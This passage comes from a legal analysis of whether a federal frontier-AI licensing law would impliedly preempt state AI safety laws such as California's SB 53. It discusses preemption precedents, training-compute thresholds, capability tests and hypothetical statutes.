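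In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), implied preemption defeated a claim that the express preemption clause did not cover. Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she argued that the car should have had an airbag. The federal car safety law also had a savings clause, under which meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Justice Breyer, writing for five Justices, agreed that the savings clause kept her claim outside the express preemption clause, but held that neither clause prevented ordinary conflict preemption. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags and other restraints while it phased them in, and a state duty to install airbags would have removed that choice.

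Both of those cases concerned conflict preemption. The Court considered implied field preemption in *Sprietsma*, the boat propeller case. Congress had barred states from setting their own boat equipment standards but preserved common-law liability. The Court found that the express preemption clause did not cover the family's lawsuit and that no conflict existed, but it still asked whether federal law occupied the field of boat safety. It concluded that federal law did not, partly because the Coast Guard did not have to write comprehensive rules for every part of a recreational boat or certify each boat, as federal officials did for tankers.

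An express clause on one subject does not always protect state power over another. In *Arizona v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that federal law occupied the field of alien registration, even though federal immigration law had an express clause on state penalties for employers. So a developer could argue that the list in section 9 concerns transparency, audits and reports, and leaves open whether federal law occupies the separate field of deciding which models are safe to release.

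### Looking for a field beyond section 9

If Congress enacted the July bill, a court would probably consider that argument but reject it. Congress regulated alien registration in detail, with its own forms, duties and penalties. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, contains no general standard that a model must meet before release, and the Under Secretary would not certify models. Under the reasoning in *Sprietsma*, a court would therefore have little basis for inferring that only the federal government may decide which models are safe. The sponsors also defined three subjects carefully, which suggests that they meant to cover only those three.

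The bill's history also weighs against a claim that federal law occupies all of frontier-model safety. A developer making that claim would be asking a court to restore something like the June clause, which the sponsors had dropped. This evidence is modest, since the June text was a discussion draft that no committee voted on. Section 5 is better evidence, because it shows that the sponsors evidently knew how to exclude state tort law when they wanted to. It would give licensed IVOs immunity from state lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, but would give developers no such immunity.

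Conflict preemption would be a greater danger to a state ban on releasing a model. Under the bill, IVOs would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and a developer could cite *Geier* to argue that a flat state ban upsets that balance. The comparison is imperfect, because in *Geier* a federal department had deliberately preserved a choice among restraints, while an IVO is a private body whose favorable report would not be a federal decision that the model should be available. The state ban would be more vulnerable if the Secretary had suspended the same model, reviewed the developer's corrections and lifted the order, because a ban based on the same danger would then contradict a specific federal finding.

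The same reasoning would apply if a state gave its attorney general power to suspend dangerous models. Neither section 8 nor section 9 would forbid this, since section 8 excludes only other federal officials and suspension is not one of the three subjects in section 9. But a state order that lasted a year without a hearing might obstruct a federal process built around short deadlines and regular review. A court could strike down that order without deciding that states have no power over frontier safety.

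The savings list begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only section 9 and would help a state less than it appears to. A general consumer protection law, which the list protects from the express clause, could still face a claim that it conflicts with the emergency process in section 8. Washington State lost part of its tanker case because Congress had limited a savings clause in a similar way. Writing "Nothing in this Act" would give states broader protection, though after *Geier* it might not save a law that actually conflicted with a federal decision.

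Trahan's floor would make it even harder for a court to find implied field preemption. It would rule out field preemption for transparency, audits and incident reports, because Congress cannot sensibly invite stricter state laws on a subject and also exclude all state laws from it. The release ban would still fall outside those subjects, but a judge would probably see no reason for Congress to welcome stricter state audits while forbidding states to set safety limits without saying so. The sponsors could remove the remaining doubt by adding release standards and suspension orders to the section, either as subjects the states may regulate or as subjects they may not.

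## Drawing the field's edge with compute or capability thresholds

The boundaries of the nuclear field were partly physical. A plant either has a reactor or it doesn't, and Congress let states take over regulation of nuclear materials only in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. The main federal AI bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but nothing about a model changes when its training passes that number. People who propose thresholds also disagree about where to put them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a limit on training compute. Those four would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. If a court held that a licensing law occupied a field, it would have to decide whether the threshold Congress chose also marked the limit of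 state power.

### Four possible fields

Suppose Congress requires a license to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, makes the license conditional on a published safety framework and incident reports, and doesn't address state law. A court that found Congress had occupied the field could define that field in at least four ways: all AI development, models above the threshold, catastrophic risk from those models, or only the duties the statute imposes. The court's choice would determine which of these state rules survived.

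| State rule | All AI development | Models above the threshold | Catastrophic risk from those models | Only the statute's own duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted |
| Report critical safety incidents | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois) | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted | Survives |
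| Pathogen test for a frontier model (hypothetical) | Preempted | Preempted | Preempted | Survives |
| Bias test for a frontier model used in hiring (hypothetical) | Preempted | Preempted | Survives | Survives |
| Pathogen test for a model below 10^26 (hypothetical) | Preempted | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |

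A court is least likely to define the preempted field as all AI development. Under that definition, a federal licensing law written for much larger models, and for other reasons, would stop a state from regulating a hospital's small diagnostic model.

A preempted field that covered every model above the threshold would be simpler to apply but hard to justify. A state could require bias testing for a hiring tool built on a smaller model but not for one built on a frontier model, and a concern about catastrophes doesn't explain that difference. Judge Wilkinson's objection in the mifepristone case would also apply, because this definition only restates what the act covers.

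If a court finds a preempted field at all, the most plausible one is catastrophic risk from models above the threshold. That would resemble the field in the nuclear cases, where states lost power over radiation hazards but kept power over a plant's economics. A cautious court might prefer a field limited to the statute's own duties, which would be closer to the tanker decision on casualty reports. The Justices in *Garcia* similarly split over whether to define a field by a procedure or by a purpose.

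### A model that crosses the line

Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. A parameter is one of a model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and using the result to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, engineers count only those parameters.

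Take a model with 4×10^11 (400 billion) active parameters and 3×10^13 (30 trillion) tokens of training data:

6 × (4×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 7.2×10^25 operations

This model is below the federal compute threshold. Its developer then uses another 3×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, bringing the total to 1.02×10^26. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications count toward the threshold, so the model would become a frontier model about 93 percent of the way through the extra training.

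If federal law displaced state law for all models above 10^26 operations, California's SB 53 would never apply to any model. SB 53 uses the same threshold, so a model would be too small for it until the model entered the federal field.

Suppose a state set a lower threshold than the federal one and required the pathogen test for every model above 10^25 operations. If the federal field were all AI development, the state could not require the test at any stage. If the field were models above the federal threshold, or their catastrophic risks, the state could require the test for the original version but not for the improved one. If the field were only the federal statute's own duties, the state could require it for both versions unless federal law also dealt with testing.

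A developer might keep selling the original version after releasing the new one. The less capable model would then be subject to a state test, while the more capable one would be subject only to federal duties, which might be weaker. The developer could also choose its regulator. It could cut the extra training by about 7 percent to stay below the threshold and under state law, or train a little longer to escape the state test.

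Proving which side of the threshold a model is on may also be difficult. The example exceeds the threshold by only 2 percent, and the six-operations formula is not that precise. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* notes that the developers of several models had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. A state attorney general might therefore need a developer's private records just to show that the state had the power to ask for them.

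Even an exact count of operations might not settle whether S. 2938 covers a system, because the bill applies to systems "trained using" more than 10^26 operations without specifying whether later modification counts. A court would probably count reinforcement learning as training, but the developer could argue otherwise. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found the same uncertainty in President Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. In the example, the fine-tuning is about 42 percent.

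SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had a separate rule for fine-tuning that used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. But the rule applied only when the starting model was already covered, so it would have missed a model trained with 7.2×10^25 operations that fine-tuning then pushed past the coverage threshold.

### Whether smaller models belong to the states

If Congress licenses only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it might be leaving smaller ones to the states, or it might want nobody to regulate them. Two Supreme Court cases about energy prices help distinguish these possibilities.

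In 1967 the Federal Power Commission, which regulated most wholesale electricity rates, decided that it had no jurisdiction over rural cooperatives supervised by the Rural Electrification Administration, a federal lending agency. Arkansas's utility regulator later claimed authority over the rates one such cooperative charged its 17 members. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that claim in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983). Justice Brennan, writing for seven Justices, accepted that a federal decision not to regulate can have "as much preemptive force as a decision to regulate" if federal officials have judged that the area should stay unregulated. But the power commission had made no such judgment; it had only interpreted the limits of its own authority, and had urged Congress to give it power over some of the cooperatives' activities.

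Justice White, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissented because he thought Congress had occupied the field of wholesale electricity rates. He stressed that before Congress acted, the Court had read the Constitution to bar states from setting such rates, and he saw no reason to think the federal statute had given them that power. His argument would not transfer well to AI, because states can regulate small models now.

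*Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.* (1988) arose after federal price controls on petroleum had ended. Congress had authorized the controls during the oil crisis of 1973, and the president's authority to impose them expired in 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico taxed oil refiners, limited wholesalers' profit margins and stopped them from passing the tax on to retailers. Oil companies argued that Congress had replaced price controls with a free market that Puerto Rico could not disturb.

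The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument without dissent. Justice Scalia wrote that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws", and that the companies could point to no statutory text imposing a free market. The ruling also mattered for future emergencies. A lawyer for state energy officials told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that states needed to be able to act on their own if Congress was slow to respond to the next crisis. State legislators make much the same argument about AI.

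Scalia left room for preemption when a federal program is still operating. He wrote that if a comprehensive scheme intentionally leaves part of its field without controls, a court can infer preemption from "inaction joined with action". He used this principle to explain *Transcontinental Pipe Line Corp. v. State Oil and Gas Board of Mississippi* (1986). Congress had removed certain natural gas purchases from a federal agency's control but kept a comprehensive system of gas regulation. The Court held that Mississippi could not regulate those purchases.

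The developer of a 7.2×10^25 model would rely on that explanation, since an AI licensing law would still be in force. The developer would have to show that small models were inside the regulated field and that Congress had deliberately left them free of controls. A threshold alone would not prove either point. Congress might set it at 10^26 because the agency could examine only a few models, or because it wanted to spare startups the cost of a federal license. Neither reason implies that California should leave small models alone. If the agency merely told the developer that its model was too small for a license, that would resemble the power commission's reading of its own jurisdiction.

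The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about which models it stops states from regulating. Section 9 mostly refers to "an AI model" of any size when it lists what states may not regulate. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as risk from a frontier model, and its clauses on disclosure and outside audits depend on that definition. A state could therefore still require published tests or audits for models below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

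The incident reporting clause is less clear because it covers safety incidents involving "an AI model" and uses the undefined phrase "catastrophic harm". Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring a report when someone stole the weights of a smaller model, even though no federal official would receive such a report. The clause's heading, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", gives a court a reason to read it more narrowly.

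### When the threshold moves

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, publish the decision, and choose the level best calculated to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. Any increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising from then on.

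If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, federal duties would no longer apply to a 5×10^26 model, but SB 53 would still cover it by its own terms. The developer would argue, as in the Mississippi gas case, that Congress had kept a comprehensive system and that federal officials had deliberately excluded this model from it. The argument would be stronger than for a model below Congress's original threshold, because the Under Secretary would have decided after public comment that models of this size don't present catastrophic risk.

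California would have a better argument from the text. Once the threshold rose, the model would no longer be a frontier model, and the ban on state disclosure and audit rules would stop covering it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", which would be an odd way to describe a power to decide when state law applies. If courts agreed with California, a developer that left the federal system would have to follow three state laws again, so some developers might prefer that the Under Secretary leave the threshold alone.

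The ban on lowering the threshold also supports state power over smaller models. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers get the same capability from less compute. If a model trained with 5×10^25 operations proved able to help someone make a pathogen, the Under Secretary could not subject it to the ordinary federal duties. A court should hesitate to infer that Congress had also barred the states from responding.

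Emergency orders are a partial exception. An order suspending a frontier model would also apply to modified versions of it and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order exempted them. The bill sets no minimum training compute for these derived models, so federal officials could suspend a small model derived from a dangerous large one, even though its developer was not required to have a framework or report incidents.

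S. 2938 leaves changes to the threshold to Congress, so the Secretary of Energy could only propose a lower threshold or one based on capability. If the Secretary proposed a threshold of 10^25 and Congress never voted, developers of smaller models could not treat that inaction as a decision to leave them unregulated, because under *Isla Petroleum* inaction alone does not preempt state law.

### How well 10^26 tracks danger

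The strongest case for the threshold is that it covers only a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rules would burden few people. But a fixed threshold covers more models as computing power grows. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that developers will have released 81 such models by the end of 2028, with a 5 percent chance of more than 148.

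A federal field that started at 10^26 training operations would cover more models every year without any decision by Congress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a successor to the 7.2×10^25 model would use 1.44×10^26 operations half a year later, which is above the threshold.

More training compute also doesn't always produce a more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on improving the model after its initial training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of initial training had it followed the trend of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI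 expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so compute has not necessarily stopped mattering, but a legal threshold based on it can put two models in the wrong order of capability.

A larger problem is inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a request. A developer can improve answers by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that relies heavily on inference. None of the legal thresholds the paper examines counts inference compute. It concludes that training compute is a useful first screen but is not enough to identify dangerous systems.

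Developers can also save training compute by reusing earlier models. In *distillation*, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators assume savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model this way. On that assumption, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained from scratch at the federal threshold. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

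Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, though researchers need compute to discover them, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

This evidence weakens any claim that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are safe enough to leave unregulated, though it doesn't mean that most of them are dangerous. A state that wanted to regulate them would do better to look for particular capabilities than to adopt a lower compute threshold that covered many harmless models.

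### Capability tests as the boundary

Congress could instead define the field by what models can do. Under the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, certain capabilities already trigger stronger security and limits on release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, Newsom asked whether rules should depend on the amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Yet SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold.

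An earlier draft of SB 1047 combined the two approaches. As Pistillo and Villalobos recount, it covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A more efficient model would therefore have been covered even if it used much less compute. The legislature dropped that language from the final bill.

A capability threshold would track danger more closely than a compute threshold, but it would be a poor boundary between federal and state power. A developer can estimate compute before training begins but can test the finished model only afterward. During training, neither the developer nor the state would know whether state rules on weight security applied. A developer might obey those rules for months and then learn from a test that the model had been under exclusive federal control all along, or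 it might assume federal control and learn that the state rules had applied.

The tests will also change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an independent verification organization's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. That is a sensible way to keep assessments current, but if test results set the limits of the field, each new method could move models between state and federal control without a vote in Congress. Justice Thomas's doubts about letting agency decisions displace state law would then be especially relevant.

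Developers would have reason to dispute the test results. If federal duties were lighter than state ones, a developer might argue that its model was dangerous enough to qualify for exclusive federal regulation. If federal duties were heavier, it would argue the opposite. Both arguments could have some support, because a model may fail a task on its first attempt and succeed after thousands. Congress would have to specify how many attempts, what tools and how much inference compute a test allowed.

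Congress could use a compute threshold to divide federal from state authority, with rules for models that are modified later or that fall below the threshold when it is raised. Capability tests could then determine which federal duties apply to models above the threshold. A disputed test might change a developer's duties to the federal agency, but it would still be clear which government had authority over the model.

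## How comprehensive a licensing law would have to be

Congress could choose a compute threshold carefully and still leave open whether its licensing law excluded the states. The precedents don't give a single answer, partly because the federal regimes differed in several ways at once. The table compares the regimes by the five field indicators.

### The precedents compared

| Regime | Federal permission | Safety standards | Text about the states | Federal interest | What the state regulated | Outcome |
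|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain warehouses | Optional license | Federal, often weak | Federal authority "exclusive" | Ordinary commerce | The licensed business | Field, on nine matters |
| Grain futures exchange | Required | Federal rules plus the exchange's own | No claim of exclusivity | Ordinary commerce | The licensed exchange | No field |
| Alien registration | Required registration | Duties in the statute | None that decided the cases | Foreign relations | Registration and identity papers | Field |
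| Nuclear power | Required at every stage | Federal, detailed | Section 274 limits state power | Defense; a former federal monopoly | Radiation releases | Field, on radiation safety |
| Flight operations | Required | Federal, detailed | Preserves injured people's remedies | National airspace | Conduct of flights | Field, in several circuits |
| Aircraft design | Required | Federal "minimum standards" | The same, plus a 1994 law that assumed state lawsuits | Safety of a product sold nationally | Liability for defects | Courts disagree |
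| Tanker design and crews | Required certificate | Federal, mandatory | None that preserved state rules | International shipping | Design, training, watches | Field |
| Port traffic | None | Federal, optional | Stricter state rules "for structures only" | Shared with local safety | Tug escorts | No field |
| Locomotive equipment | Federal inspection | Federal power, partly unused | None | Interstate railroads | Firebox doors, cab curtains | Field |
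| Prescription drugs | Required | Federal, detailed | State law yields to a "direct and positive conflict" | Ordinary health | Warnings, access to drugs | No field |

The table rules out some simple explanations, but ten rows are too few to prove a rule. Judges also choose which features to stress after hearing both sides.

The detail of federal regulation doesn't determine whether it displaces state law. The FDA controls drugs from the first human trial to the wording of the label, yet the states kept much of their power. Wisconsin lost its law requiring cab curtains on locomotives even though federal officials had written no rule on them. Mandatory licensing doesn't explain the results either. Drug makers and the Chicago exchange needed federal permission and remained subject to state law, while federal licenses were optional for warehouses, and those that held them escaped much of state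 law.

Whether a federal licensing law displaces state laws is easier to predict from what its text says about state power than from how comprehensive it is. Where Congress included language that bore directly on state power, as it did for warehouses, reactors and drugs, the outcome followed that language. If an AI licensing law included such language, its effect on state safety laws would be fairly easy to predict.

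However, courts have held that federal law occupied the fields of flight operations, tankers, locomotives and alien registration without any comparable sentence in the statute. The first three involve vehicles that cross state lines, whose operators could not easily change the crew or equipment at each border, and the fourth involves foreign governments. The Supreme Court's main rulings of this type also date from 1926 to 1978, when it was less wary of implied fields than it is now. Even for vehicles there are exceptions, as two courts refused to find that federal law occupied the field of drone flights.

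The comparison with vehicles would help a developer fight a state order to change how a model behaves. It would help less against the duties in California, New York and Illinois, which don't require a different model in each state.

### What published analysis adds

Few writers have published detailed analysis of what a court would infer from a frontier licensing law with no clause on state law. Most address express preemption, especially the failed moratorium of 2025.

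Hung comes closest to a general test. He argues that when Congress claims a whole field, it must do so clearly and show that it is ready to regulate. He also reports that scholars question whether AI regulation is the kind of national imperative that justified preemption in the Arizona immigration case. A court could sensibly consider whether Congress is ready when a statute is ambiguous, but it can't treat readiness as a strict requirement, because the majority in the warehouse case accepted federal rules weaker than the state rules they displaced.

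Bullock wants the scope of preemption to match the scope of the federal policy. If Congress enacted only whistleblower protections and transparency rules, it should displace only state laws on those two subjects, while a more comprehensive framework might justify displacing more. This is advice to legislators, but a judge could reason the same way when deciding how much state law a statute without a preemption clause displaces.

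Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, makes a much bolder claim in WLF (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation commentary. He writes that a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would enable agencies to occupy the entire field of AI regulation and so impliedly preempt state AI laws. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to help agencies develop "voluntary best practices".

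The bill itself seems unlikely to displace state law through voluntary guidance. A voluntary practice imposes no duty on a developer, and it's hard to see how it could give the developer a right to be free of state duties. Agencies might later write binding rules under their existing statutes, but the preemptive effect of those rules would depend on those statutes. If voluntary guidance were enough, Congress could hardly fund any work on AI standards without accidentally displacing state law.

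### Three invented statutes

Three hypothetical statutes help show how much the federal program and the text about the states each contribute:

- **Statute A** requires federal clearance before a developer deploys a frontier model. The developer submits its own test results and a description of its safeguards, and the agency decides from those documents.
- **Statute B** requires one license to train a frontier model and another to deploy it. The agency sets binding safety standards, inspects developers, and can revoke either license.
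- **Statute C** is Statute B with one more sentence, under which states may regulate frontier models only for purposes other than protection against catastrophic risk.

Statutes A and B do not mention the states. The predictions below are original analysis based on the precedents, and no court has considered a statute like any of these. The predictions assume that the agency is already operating and that the state duties are roughly those already enacted. The odds in the last row are rough guesses, useful mainly for showing how much the statutes differ.

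| | Statute A | Statute B | Statute C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Survives | Probably survives | Preempted |
| Yearly outside audit | Survives | Close, but probably survives | Preempted |
| Report safety incidents | Survives | At serious risk | Preempted as now written |
| Chance that a court finds an occupied field | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 4 | About 9 in 10 |

#### Statute A: clearance on paper

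A developer's best argument under Statute A is that the agency can refuse to clear a model, so clearance means a federal official has looked at the risks and accepted them. A state that disagrees would then be in the same position as Washington when it turned away federally certified tankers. But none of the three state duties bars a model. The agency also has no published standards, so a court could rarely tell what the agency had decided about any particular risk.

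The developer could also argue that companies will be less candid with the agency if a state makes them publish similar information. The state could answer that the agency's copy stays confidential and that California already lets developers redact sensitive passages.

The developer would complain that a bad audit report undermines a federal clearance. Illinois has a good reply, because its auditor checks whether the company keeps its own promises, which the agency never examined. Incident reporting is the least likely of the three to be displaced. The developer could object to having to report twice, but most incidents would happen after clearance, when the agency's work was over.

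#### Statute B: a full licensing regime with no text on the states

Under Statute B, the developer would have a serious argument that federal law occupies the field, because the agency would approve the training run, set the safety standards, inspect the company and supervise the finished model. As Judge Matthes reasoned about Minnesota's discharge limits, a state that controls one part of such a system may end up controlling the rest.

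The states would answer that Matthes had section 274 and an unusually clear committee report, while Statute B has neither. Congress would also have passed Statute B knowing that three states had frontier AI laws. Federal drug regulation is about as comprehensive as Statute B and has not displaced the states. The states should usually win on these points, though a judge who thought catastrophic risk called for a single regulator might disagree.

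If the court found no field, it would have to compare each state duty with what the agency had done:

- **Publication.** The developer would say that binding federal standards have replaced its own framework, so a state fine for breaking the framework enforces a second standard. The state would say that publication tells residents what a company does and leaves the license alone. The duty to publish is therefore safer than the duty to comply with what the company has published.
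- **Audit.** Federal inspectors and a private auditor could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, and the auditor's access to unredacted records would create another place from which secrets could leak. Illinois could rely on the plasma case unless the agency had considered outside audits and rejected them.
- **Incident reports.** An agency that inspects and revokes licenses will almost certainly need reports of its own. If Congress ordered it to specify them, the tanker ruling on casualty reports would favor the developer even without a field. The state's best reply is that its emergency officials need the information too.

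#### Statute C: one more sentence

Under Statute C, the developer would mostly need to quote the added sentence. All three state legislatures built their laws around a definition of catastrophic risk, so the states could not easily claim that the laws serve another purpose.

Statute C arguably no longer tests implied preemption, because the word "only" nearly states the exclusion outright. Congress could instead copy section 274 more closely and provide that nothing in the act affects state power to regulate for other purposes. A court would then have to infer the exclusion, as the Eighth Circuit did for reactors, but would probably reach the same result.

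The states' best response would be to give their laws a purpose other than safety. A legislature could require publication to keep companies from misleading customers, audits to check the companies' claims, and incident reports to help emergency services. California succeeded with a similar argument about the cost of nuclear waste, but Vermont failed because a federal appeals court concluded from legislators' statements about the Vermont Yankee plant that their real concern was radiation.

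A rewritten version of SB 53 would probably be preempted, as Vermont's nuclear statutes were. A law requiring every company in the state to tell emergency officials about any life-threatening event would have a much better chance of surviving, because it would apply equally to AI developers and chemical plants. Congress could list the subjects states may not regulate, rather than the purposes they may not pursue, so that courts would not have to examine legislators' motives, an inquiry Justice Gorsuch criticized in Virginia Uranium v. Warren.

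#### The clause without the inspectors

Statutes B and C create the same federal program, but the predictions for the state duties differ sharply. Adding the same sentence to Statute A would probably have a similar effect, even though its agency would have no standards or inspectors. The warehouse case supports this prediction. A court would be reluctant to ignore the sentence, although Hung's argument about capacity would be most appealing against such a statute.

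The move from Statute A to Statute B matters less. Standards, inspections and revocation raise the odds that a court will find the field occupied, mainly because they give a developer more federal decisions to cite. Congress could add many more regulatory provisions to Statute B, and a judge looking for evidence about the states' role could still find that it resembled drug law.

### National security as a dominant federal interest

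A developer facing Statute B might argue that the federal interest makes up for the missing text. The White House took a similar view in its March 2026 legislative framework, which said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes this passage and replies that these are reasons for Congress to regulate, not reasons why states cannot.

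That reply is correct but incomplete, because courts treat a dominant federal interest as evidence of what Congress intended. The developer's case would be strongest if Congress had tied licensing to diplomacy. Suppose Statute B carried out a treaty on dangerous models and let the president tighten or relax license conditions depending on whether other countries complied. A state that banned a licensed model would then take away something the president could offer in negotiations.

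*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) shows how the Supreme Court might handle that case. Massachusetts had restricted its purchases from companies doing business in Burma, and Congress then passed its own sanctions. The Court struck down the state law because it conflicted with the federal one. The state law reduced the president's discretion over sanctions, reached people and investments that Congress had chosen to leave alone, and interfered with a strategy that Congress had told the president to develop with other countries. The Court declined to decide whether federal law also occupied the field.

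The states would rely on their traditional power to protect health and safety. In *Federalism and the New National Security*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2025) distinguish a state that tries to protect its residents from a security threat from one that tries to criticize or change a foreign government. They find support in a footnote to *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. The footnote suggests that field preemption might be appropriate when a state simply takes a position on foreign policy. When a state acts within its traditional powers, it might make sense to require a conflict before finding its law preempted, and a clearer or more substantial conflict where the state's concern is more important.

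Deeks and Eichensehr suggest several questions for judges, and SB 53 does well on them:

- **Does the law concern a traditional state responsibility, and is that its real aim?** The legislature wanted to prevent mass casualties and very large property damage, and nothing in the act's duties suggests that this was a pretext.
- **Does it single out particular countries?** It applies to frontier developers wherever they are based.
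- **Does it draw on federal standards?** Its compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California will accept designated federal reporting rules.

Two 2023 trial court decisions show how much the choice of preemption theory can matter. New Jersey had imposed its own sanctions on companies with ties to Russia, and a federal judge blocked them because they were less carefully targeted than the federal sanctions, without ruling on field preemption. Montana had banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and another federal judge found that the ban both conflicted with federal negotiations and intruded on the exclusive federal power over foreign affairs. Deeks and Eichensehr call the finding about exclusive federal power unnecessary and worry that such broad rulings will keep states from filling gaps in federal policy.

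The Montana decision shows that a judge can still be inclined to define a field by foreign affairs. But Montana's law targeted one Chinese company, and the state AI laws have no comparable target. The Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely*, the Bagram bombing case, also came after their article and moved the law in the direction they wanted.

A national security argument would help a developer most in disputes over specific information or federal decisions, such as an order to keep a newly discovered vulnerability secret. It is much weaker support for barring states from regulating catastrophic risks altogether, because a state has as good a reason as the federal government to protect its residents from them. Treaty obligations or detailed findings by Congress would strengthen the argument for Statute B, but probably not enough to substitute for an explicit provision on state law.

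### Whether courts still find new fields

The Supreme Court still applies field preemption, but in recent decades it has mostly done so in fields it recognized long ago. The Arizona decision of 2012 relied on a 1941 ruling, the asbestos case on one from 1926, and the 2000 tanker decision on one from 1978. The Court declined to recognize new fields in cases about boat safety and false statements on tax forms.

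Lower courts now disagree over whether a later version of the statute that governed the Chicago grain exchange displaces state law in a new field. Kalshi runs a market where people trade contracts on events, including who will win a game. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, oversees it as a "designated contract market", much as the Secretary of Agriculture once oversaw the Chicago exchange. Several states consider its sports contracts unlicensed gambling. Since 1947, Congress has added a clause giving the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over certain trading, so Kalshi can cite statutory text that was not available to the Chicago exchange.

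In April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for Kalshi. According to Holland & Knight's *Federal Appeals Court* (2026), the majority held that field and conflict preemption protected Kalshi's contracts from New Jersey's gambling laws. Because the ruling was preliminary, Kalshi had to show only a reasonable chance of winning, which can be less than even. Judge Roth, who had found a very broad field of aviation safety in *Abdullah*, dissented.

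The Ninth Circuit later ruled for Nevada, holding that the contracts were sports bets, not the federally regulated "swaps" Kalshi claimed they were. A Kalshi spokesperson told CBS News, in *Court hands U.S. states a win*, that the judges still agreed that states cannot regulate trading on a federally licensed exchange. Kalshi lost the case, so its account deserves some caution, but it suggests that the dispute may partly be about which contracts belong on the exchange.

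In September, a unanimous three-judge Sixth Circuit panel rejected Kalshi's arguments in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). It held that the contracts weren't swaps, and added that Kalshi would lose even if they were. National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Deepens Circuit Split* (2026) explains that the court read the "exclusive jurisdiction" clause as dividing work between federal agencies. The court found that Congress had not occupied the field, because it had preserved some state law, expressly preempted other state law, and let states enforce the federal act.

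The last of those reasons would help states if Congress let their attorneys general enforce an AI license, at least alongside other evidence.

Other parts of the ruling would help states less. The judges gave the presumption against preemption particular force because states have long regulated gambling, but states have no such history with frontier AI. The judges also accepted that the clause displaces direct state regulation of how an exchange obtains its license and operates, but not state laws that burden it only incidentally. Because SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, whereas Ohio's gambling law applies to anyone who takes bets, a developer could argue that SB 53 directly regulates the licensed business.

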